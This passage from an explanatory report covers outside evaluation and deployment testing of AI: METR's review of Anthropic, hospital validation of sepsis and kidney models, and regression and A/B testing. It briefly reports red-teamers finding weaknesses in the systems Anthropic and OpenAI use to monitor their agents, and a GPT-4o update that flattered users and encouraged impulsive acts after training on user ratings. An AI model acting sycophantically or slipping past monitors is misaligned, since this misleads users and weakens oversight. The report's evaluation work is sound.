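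Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training metrics, the computing power used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR therefore checked the company's records instead of testing its models.

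METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

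Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and indicate which findings depended on the missing material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) had reported in October that Anthropic would have no veto over METR's findings. That was true of the conclusions, but Anthropic controlled most of the key evidence, so no other team can repeat the analysis. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, which would let someone besides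 METR and Anthropic examine it.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

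The public wording was technically compatible with 1.97, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. It also made a sharper distinction than the data supported, given how wide METR's interval was for a closely related measure. METR found the problem only because it had both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

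METR and Anthropic had disagreed earlier, in May, when METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions.

### What companies do with the findings

An outside test prevents harm only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which appeared in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies do. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed down the findings:

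| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 (86%) |

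A measure counted as a response only if the company documented it specifically, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The 86% would therefore include cases where a company fixed a fault quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. The figure is better read as an upper limit on how often companies ignored serious findings. The sample also leaves out faults that evaluators report privately and never publish, which may include many that companies fixed before release. But companies did not have to show that their measures worked, so some of the 25 responses may have been ineffective.

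The researchers found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying fixes, like those in the food, drug, energy, transport and finance industries. Meanwhile, the shop can send its supplier any published finding about the model it rents, ask what has changed, and repeat the test if the answer is vague.

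### Cost, secrecy, dependence and scarce staff

The best argument for outside testing is that outsiders find faults that developers have missed. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found new vulnerabilities. Both accounts come from METR's *Updates*, so they give only METR's side, but each company had opened its systems to the testers and had little reason to leave a false claim uncorrected.

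These exercises also weaken the objection that outside testing costs too much, since a company that trains such models can easily afford a few weeks of one or two people's time. Larger schemes are expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. The shop can't afford anything similar, but it can read published results for free and spend its own budget on testing the assistant.

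Companies also worry about leaks. An evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an obvious target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and in May tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and METR (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, held workshops with 39 experts to match each kind of access to its risks. Matching access to risk seems better than treating all access alike, since METR learned a great deal at Anthropic without a copy of any model. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train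 on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides.

Dependence on the tested company is harder to fix. Anthropic's criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR avoids fees; donors fund it, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and in August it reported about $71 million in commitments over six months.

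METR still depends on companies for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR admits that its need for good relations affected its judgement, for example about which redactions to dispute. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant. An evaluator might reasonably drop weak claims anyway, but readers can't see which ones METR left out.

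*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the evaluators' wider ties to the industry. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, calls for "meaningfully independent" evaluators, but several members share funders and staff, and the head of one used to advise OpenAI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the group's independence standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the tested company and pending job offers, and the standard does not address an evaluator's fear of losing future access.

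These gaps are worth closing, but they don't show that the evaluations are biased. METR has publicly disagreed with two of Anthropic's risk reports, which an evaluator beholden to the company would have avoided. But Anthropic allowed those criticisms, and outsiders can't know about evaluations that never began because the evaluator expected trouble. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned evaluators to companies, a company couldn't replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

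More money won't quickly produce more qualified evaluators or better methods. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model was trained to do well on it. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, wants companies to publish the evidence so that others can develop standards. Publishing it would conflict directly with the secrecy under which METR got its access.

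Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept the records and reported the results accurately. If Cotra is right, no auditor can yet certify that a model is safe from loss of control, but a company that passes its audit could easily give the public the impression that its model is.

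## Checks by deployers on their own data

Even if a developer passes the kind of audit Illinois will require, a hospital that buys the product still doesn't know whether it works on the hospital's own patients. Those patients may be sicker than the people in the developer's tests, and the hospital's laboratory may take longer to return results. Local validation is meant to check whether the product works there. It usually starts with past cases, moves on to live data, and ends with choosing an alert threshold that suits the hospital. Hospitals have published more about this work than most deployers have, especially about predictive AI, which calculates a patient's risk from the medical record.

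### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible alert threshold. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

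$$\text{AUROC}=P(S_1>S_0)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(S_1=S_0)$$

where $S_1$ is the score of a random patient who develops sepsis and $S_0$ is the score of a random patient who doesn't. A model that always ranks the first patient higher has an AUROC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital admissions and found an AUROC of 0.63. This means that, given pairs of patients in which one had sepsis and the other didn't, the model ranked about 37 in 100 pairs the wrong way round. At the threshold the researchers used, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined this result with two later studies and got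 an AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.70.

The AUROC also varied by hospital, ranging from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. Another Epic model, which predicts whether a patient's condition will worsen, reached 0.79 in outside tests, close to the 0.80 Epic reported. A buyer therefore can't correct for optimism by subtracting a fixed amount from every vendor's figure.

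*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one cause of the poor results was the model's use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards comes too late to warn the doctor.

### Replaying past cases

Stored records are a convenient place to start because they already show what happened to each patient. Staff choose a recent period, write down what counts as a case, and have the model score every patient using only the information available at the time.

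Deployers also have to decide when a warning counts as early. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, at four US health systems. They first set the cutoff for its scores at the time a patient met the clinical criteria for sepsis. They then moved the cutoff earlier, to the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The AUROC fell slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. For the cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the site.

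The unit of counting can change the result much more. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a typical patient at Michigan received 93 scores. When each hospital stay is counted once, about one in eight of the patients the model flagged there developed sepsis. When each score is counted separately, staff would have to check 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Counting by stay suits a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watchlist. If a nurse has to visit the bedside after every alert, counting by score is closer to the workload, though the hospital can reduce that workload by silencing repeat alerts for some hours.

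A small hospital may have too few cases to measure a model's sensitivity precisely. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients in a year, 50 of them develop sepsis, and the model catches 30. The measured sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 46% to 72%. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) suggests that similar hospitals pool their data and that vendors supply ready-made validation tools. Pooling narrows the interval, but it can hide a hospital where the model barely works, as the nine-hospital network shows.

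### The silent run

In a silent run, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, the model works on live data but clinicians don't see its output. Staff store each score with its time and inputs, then compare it with what happened to the patient. The model must stay unchanged during the run, or the results will mix several versions.

Testing a model on live data can reveal faults that tests on stored records miss. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, gives two examples. A data feed may be connected wrongly, or the past cases used in the test may have been badly chosen. If staff left out patients for a reason that became known only later, the model will be used on kinds of patients that were not in the test.

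*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent run at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The team had built a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether a child's swollen kidney has a blockage that needs surgery. On held-back cases from the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients while the doctors treating them saw none of its predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50. The model had flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 0%.

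Most of the drop came from the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team converted the new images to JPEG before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The new patients were also younger on average (35 weeks compared with 61), and a larger share of the blocked kidneys were on the right, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Because the team had found the JPEG fix by experimenting on the same cases, it needed new cases for a fair test. It retrained the model on both sets of data, and a second silent run gave an AUROC of 0.91.

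Deployers can test language models in a similar way. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a trial at Singapore General Hospital in which five nurses and five junior doctors had to make their decisions about patients preparing for surgery before consulting the chatbot. They then recorded whether its advice matched the senior physician's. This measures agreement with a physician, who can also be wrong. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends silent runs for high-risk uses of language models.

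The online shop could disconnect its assistant's refund tool and have the assistant draft a reply to every customer while staff continue to answer. The shop can grade each draft as a single reply but can't see how the conversation would have continued from it, because the customer responds to the employee instead. Developers face the same limit when they replay old conversations.

Published silent runs vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent runs in articles from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site had established. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines for silent runs exist. A hospital should therefore ask what a vendor compared the scores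 with in its silent run, since some runs may have tested little more than the software connection.

### Comparing groups of people

A good overall result can hide poor performance for some patients, so staff calculate sensitivity and specificity separately by sex, age, ethnicity and any other factor that might matter, such as the make of scanner. The counts in each group quickly become small, as the Toronto results show. The last column applies Wilson's formula to the counts from the second silent run.

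| Group | Blocked kidneys | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 69 | 97% | 53% | 90% |
| Girls | 6 | 100% | 59% | 61% |
| Swelling on the left | 61 | 97% | 48% | 89% |
| Swelling on the right | 13 | 100% | 60% | 77% |
| Swelling on both sides | 1 | 100% | 58% | 21% |

Kwong and colleagues conclude that sensitivity above 90% in every group supports the model's safety. The data support this reasonably well for boys, but the result for girls is based on six kidneys and the result for swelling on both sides is based on one. The 75 blocked kidneys also came from only 28 children, so the uncertainty is larger than it appears in the table. A hospital in this position can keep collecting cases and, until it has enough, have a doctor check every negative result in the smallest groups.

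For the second sepsis model, Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity other than those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. But as with the shop's automatic check, if sensitivity and specificity are the same for two groups, a smaller share of alerts will be correct in the group where the condition is rarer.

### Setting the threshold for the place

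The same thing happens between hospitals. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85% everywhere. If a share $p$ of patients have the condition, the share of alerts that are right (the precision) is

$$\frac{0.60\,p}{0.60\,p+0.15\,(1-p)}$$

For 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals, this gives:

| | 5% have the condition | 15% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 50 | 150 |
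| Correct alerts | 30 | 90 |
| False alerts | 142.5 | 127.5 |
| Alerts that are right | 17% | 41% |

At the first hospital, five in six alerts would be false, and nurses might start to ignore them, while nurses at the second might find the same model useful. The AUROC would not reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how common the condition is.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity change from place to place as well. Wong and colleagues chose the threshold at each health system that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in their analysis:

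| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases. MetroHealth has the lowest rate of sepsis of the four health systems, but its alerts are right more often than Michigan's because its specificity is much higher. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would be right. Wong and colleagues think the model does better where more patients arrive with sepsis already developing, and worse at specialist centres with complicated cases. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past data before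 using it, so a hospital that skips this step may get different results.

These figures leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches none of them, it catches about $0.60\times0.70$, or 42%, of all the sepsis cases there, far below the headline sensitivity.

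The threshold also has to suit the number of alerts staff can handle. At Michigan's threshold, the model would flag about 19 of every 100 patients, of whom two or three would develop sepsis. Kwong and colleagues aimed for a sensitivity of 90% because missing a blocked kidney is especially harmful. They accepted a specificity of 54%, so the model flagged nearly half of the kidneys that weren't blocked. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run in Britain's National Health Service. The results helped staff configure the software before radiologists saw any of its output.

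### Checking again

Staff should repeat the comparison after any change to the model, the scanners, the record system or the way doctors treat the condition. They should also repeat it at regular intervals, in case the model's performance drifts. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that followed four models for two and a half years and found that they got gradually worse, most noticeably at about one year, so a yearly check is a reasonable minimum. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

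Rechecks are harder to interpret than the original validation because staff now act on the alerts. If early treatment prevents sepsis, a correct alert looks like a false one. Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, which is some reassurance.

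Replacing one model with another allows a cleaner comparison. When the four health systems switched to the second version, they left the first running silently, so both scored the same patients. The new model did better at every site, and the old one's alerts were right only 7% to 14% of the time. Other deployers could do the same whenever a vendor offers an upgrade.

### What a randomised trial adds

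A silent run can't show whether the system helps patients, because nobody acts on its output. An accurate model may change nothing if doctors had already spotted the same patients or if they ignore its alerts. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the system. The two groups are then alike on average, so any difference in results larger than chance would produce comes from the system.

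Gommers and colleagues published the full results of such a trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial included about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast cancer screening. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to the cancer news site ecancer.

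The trial tested the software and radiologists working together, as they would in a health service. A test on stored images could have measured the software's accuracy, but not how radiologists respond to it.

The trial also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. This matters because some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screenings. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether AI reduces them. The trial is much better evidence than a vendor's AUROC, but a hospital elsewhere would still need local validation, because results could differ in a country with different scanners or less experienced radiologists.

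Few deployers can run a trial of this size. *AI as an intervention* acknowledges that such trials are expensive and suggests using silent runs to measure something closely related to the outcome that matters. A hospital can also run a small trial of its own. *DEPLOYR* can randomly withhold a model's output from staff, so a hospital could show sepsis alerts for half its patients and compare how soon each group gets antibiotics. Nurses who care for both groups may become more alert to sepsis in general, which would make the measured benefit too small.

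### How many US hospitals check their models

The American Hospital Association's annual technology survey asks hospitals what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report these answers from hospitals that use predictive AI:

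| | Accuracy | Bias | After implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few models, 2023 | 80% | 73% | Not asked |
| At least a few models, 2024 | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| All or most models, 2023 | 63% | 44% | Not asked |
| All or most models, 2024 | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Don't know, 2024 | 15% | 21% | 18% |

Chang and colleagues seem to include the "don't know" answers in the total. If so, only about 3% of hospitals said they evaluate none of their models for accuracy. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health technology, so a "don't know" is worrying. Someone else may be doing the checks, but the results apparently don't reach the person responsible for the software.

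Other publications give lower figures. Bielick and colleagues write that only 61% of 2,425 hospitals evaluate accuracy locally and 44% assess bias, citing a study by Nong and colleagues. These numbers come from the 2023 round of the same survey, and they match the share that checked all or most models. (The 2,425 were all the hospitals that said whether they use predictive AI. Only 1,696 used it.) The difference between 61% and 82% for accuracy has three parts:

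- 2 points come from differences between the two analyses of the 2023 data (61% and 63%).
- 8 points come from the change between 2023 and 2024 (63% to 71%).
- 11 points come from also counting hospitals that check only some or a few of their models (71% to 82%).

For bias, the first part is zero and the last two are 13 and 17 points. Differences in what counts as checking therefore account for more than half of the apparent conflict over each measure. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed both rounds separately and got almost the same figures as Chang and colleagues for all or most models.

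*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports somewhat lower shares for 2024: 66% for accuracy, 53% for bias and 53% for monitoring after deployment. A likely reason is that its figures include hospitals whose predictive tools aren't built into the record system, and those hospitals tend to have invested less in the tools.

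These figures probably overstate how much checking happens at each hospital. Only about half of the hospitals responded. The analysts weighted the answers for size, location and similar differences, but the weights can't correct for hospitals that replied because they were proud of their work. Like LangChain's survey, this one sets no minimum for what counts as a check. The question also accepts data from the wider health system, so a hospital can answer yes when only a sister hospital ran the test. The range from 0.54 to 0.72 within one network shows that a result from one hospital may not hold at another.

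In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals using predictive AI evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in larger systems. For bias, the shares were 31% and 62%. Bielick and colleagues question whether hospitals that can't afford to evaluate a system should be using it. Ruling this out seems too strict for software that predicts missed appointments, but reasonable for software that warns of sepsis.

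### Generative AI in hospitals

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI by 2025. They describe this as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure of 32% covered only tools built into the record system. Counted the same way, the 2025 figure is 61%, nearly double. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts clinical notes. About a third had a chatbot for patients.

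Richwine and colleagues report what hospitals use and who built it, but not how hospitals evaluate it. The 2024 survey provides some indirect evidence. Among hospitals that used predictive AI but didn't consistently evaluate it, 28% had already adopted generative AI. Among those that consistently did all three kinds of check, 40% had adopted generative AI and another 40% planned to within a year. After Everson and colleagues adjusted for other differences between hospitals, those with thorough checks were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than to be using it already. Careful hospitals may have been waiting until they could test it, though the survey didn't ask why.

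Few published studies test generative medical AI on real patients or their data. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 8,532 registered trials of medical AI and found almost none that tested generative systems on new patients. Bielick and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, only 5% of which used real patient data.

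A hospital can validate note-drafting software locally, even though it can't calculate an AUROC for a drafted note. If patients agree to let the hospital keep the recordings temporarily, clinicians can compare a random sample of 100 with the drafts and count the invented and missing facts. They should use the unedited drafts, because the notes in the medical record include doctors' corrections.

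## Deciding on release: regression tests and staged rollout

A hospital's or shop's test results apply only to the version it tested. When the supplier replaces the model or staff edit the instructions, someone has to decide whether the new version is good enough to release. Suppose the shop wants to move its assistant to a cheaper model. A careful team would work in this order:

1. Rerun the existing test cases on the new version (regression tests).
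2. Compare the results with a pass mark set beforehand.
3. Run the new version on live questions beside the old one, without sending its replies (a shadow run).
4. Give it to a small, random share of customers.
5. Compare its results with those of the old version (an A/B test).
6. Extend it to everyone, and keep the old version ready in case of trouble.

Correcting a phone number requires only the first two steps. Forrester's *Trustworthy AI Won’t Scale Without A New Quality Playbook* recommends stricter release conditions for high-risk uses and lighter ones for other uses.

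### Repeating the tests after every change

A newer model can make a product worse because engineers have adjusted the instructions and tools to the old model's behavior. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year, 45% said they either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model. For 70%, the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering work.

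The shop should therefore run its regression tests after a change to any part of the system, including the policy documents and filters. Quick rule-based checks can run on every edit, and the full set of 400 cases can run overnight. Jackson and Khan, at the Canadian research institute the Vector Institute, included automated nightly regression reports in their method for testing agents. Staff should keep dated versions of the test set, because scores from two runs are no longer comparable if someone corrects five answer keys between them.

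A higher pass total can hide new failures. Suppose the old version passes 368 cases and the new one passes 372. Twenty-four cases could have improved while 20 got worse, and staff should read all 20. To find out how many verdicts change by chance, they can run the old version twice. If about 40 verdicts differ between those two runs, the 44 changes are probably mostly noise, but if only five differ, most are real.

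### Setting the pass mark first

A team with a launch date is likely to find reasons to accept a score just below the passing mark, so it should write that mark down before it sees any results. The shop might require 360 passes out of 400, no wrong payments when each refund case is run five times, and an explanation for each case that the new version fails and the old one passed. Princeton University researchers recommend minimum levels for consistency as well as safety, and compare this to safety standards in aviation.

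Luck still affects which versions pass. With a pass mark of 360 out of 400, a version that handles 92% of such questions correctly will pass about 94% of the time, but a version that handles only 88% correctly will also pass about one time in eight. A higher pass mark would reject more of the bad versions, but also more of the good ones.

*Agent Testing & Evaluations*, an online guide, describes two ways to enforce a pass mark. A developer can run the tests and give a reviewer the results, or software can block the release automatically when a score is too low. The automatic block is harder to dispute, but a reviewer may notice a problem that none of the scores measure. A developer can also combine the two, letting software reject versions that score too low and having a person approve the rest.

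### Shadow runs and small releases

In a shadow run, the old version still answers customers while the new version generates replies they don't see, as in the hospital's silent run. Staff can concentrate on the conversations where the two versions disagree, such as when only one offers a refund. The shop pays to run both versions and, as with any silent run, can't see how customers would react to the new replies.

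That requires a small release, which engineers call a canary release. The shop might start with 1% of customers, then expand to 10% and later to half. It should randomly assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version, so that customers don't switch between versions from one conversation to the next.

The first stage is good for finding obvious faults. If the new version can't use the refund tool at all, a few dozen conversations will reveal it. Each stage also has to last long enough for failures to surface, since a customer whose refund never arrives may wait a week before complaining.

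### How many conversations an A/B test needs

Suppose the old version gives a seriously wrong answer in 1% of conversations, and the shop wants to know if the new one does so in 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good, the number of conversations in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

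where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. This gives

$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.0099+0.0196)}{0.01^2}\approx 2{,}300$$

The number grows quickly as failures get rarer. The last two columns show how long the test would take if the deployer split all its conversations evenly between the versions.

| Rise in failures | Conversations in each group | At 10,000 a month | At 500 a month |
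|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 1 day | 24 days |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 2 weeks | 9 months |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 5 months | 8 years |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 4 years | 78 years |

An even split is fastest but puts half the customers at risk. If only a tenth of the larger shop's customers got the new version, testing for a rise from 1% to 2% would take about seven weeks, but only about 1,600 conversations would involve the new version.

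These figures also assume that someone grades every conversation correctly. With the AI judge from the earlier example, which catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good replies, the share of flagged conversations would rise only from 5.75% to 6.5%. Detecting that increase would take about 16,000 conversations in each group, seven times as many as with perfect grading. The chance of a false alarm also rises, from 5% to about 14%, if the shop checks the results five times during the test and stops as soon as the difference seems significant.

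A small deployer can't wait 9 months, so it will usually release without knowing whether failures have doubled. A shadow run may help, because both versions answer the same questions. About 780 questions are enough if the new version fails on every question the old one fails on, plus an equal number of others, but the deployer needs the full 2,300 if the two versions fail on unrelated questions.

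For rare harms, neither kind of deployer should rely on an A/B test. They should instead include many examples of the rare situation in the test set, such as 300 conversations in which a customer demands a refund to someone else's card, and set a limit in the payment software. If the new version pays the wrong person during a small release, the shop should stop the release immediately, without waiting for a statistically significant difference.

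### A way back

To return to the old version, the shop needs the old instructions, documents and tool settings as well as the old model. If it restores only the model, the old model will run with instructions written for its replacement. The team should decide in advance who can order the switch back and what would trigger it, then practise it once. It should also check when the supplier plans to retire the old model.

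Going back to the old version doesn't recover money already paid, and the shop may have to honour promises the new version made, as Air Canada did. That is another reason to begin with few customers.

### The over-agreeable ChatGPT update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive acts. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

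The offline evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results and released the update because the trial users liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

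A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. One change in the update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the A/B test also counted. Learning to please people would lead a model both to give bad advice and to score well on the test. The shop would make a similar mistake if it judged its assistant only by customer satisfaction.

OpenAI also found that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have caused the problem. A team that tests its changes one at a time still has to test the version that contains all of them.

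The testers' unease turned out to be justified, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that prove harmless. Blocking every release that somebody dislikes would be too strict, but a vague objection is a good reason to write a specific test. Here, staff could have given both versions 100 conversations in which a user proposes a reckless plan, and counted how often each version encouraged it.

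By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the update was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat personality and reliability problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good, and in some cases let volunteers try a new version first.

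### Faults that Claude's tests missed

The company that serves a model can also make it worse without retraining it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
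- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.
- An update to the code that picks each token exposed a fault in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for chips. The system then sometimes dropped the most probable token.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and releases changes to small groups first. The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so complaints seemed to have no common cause.

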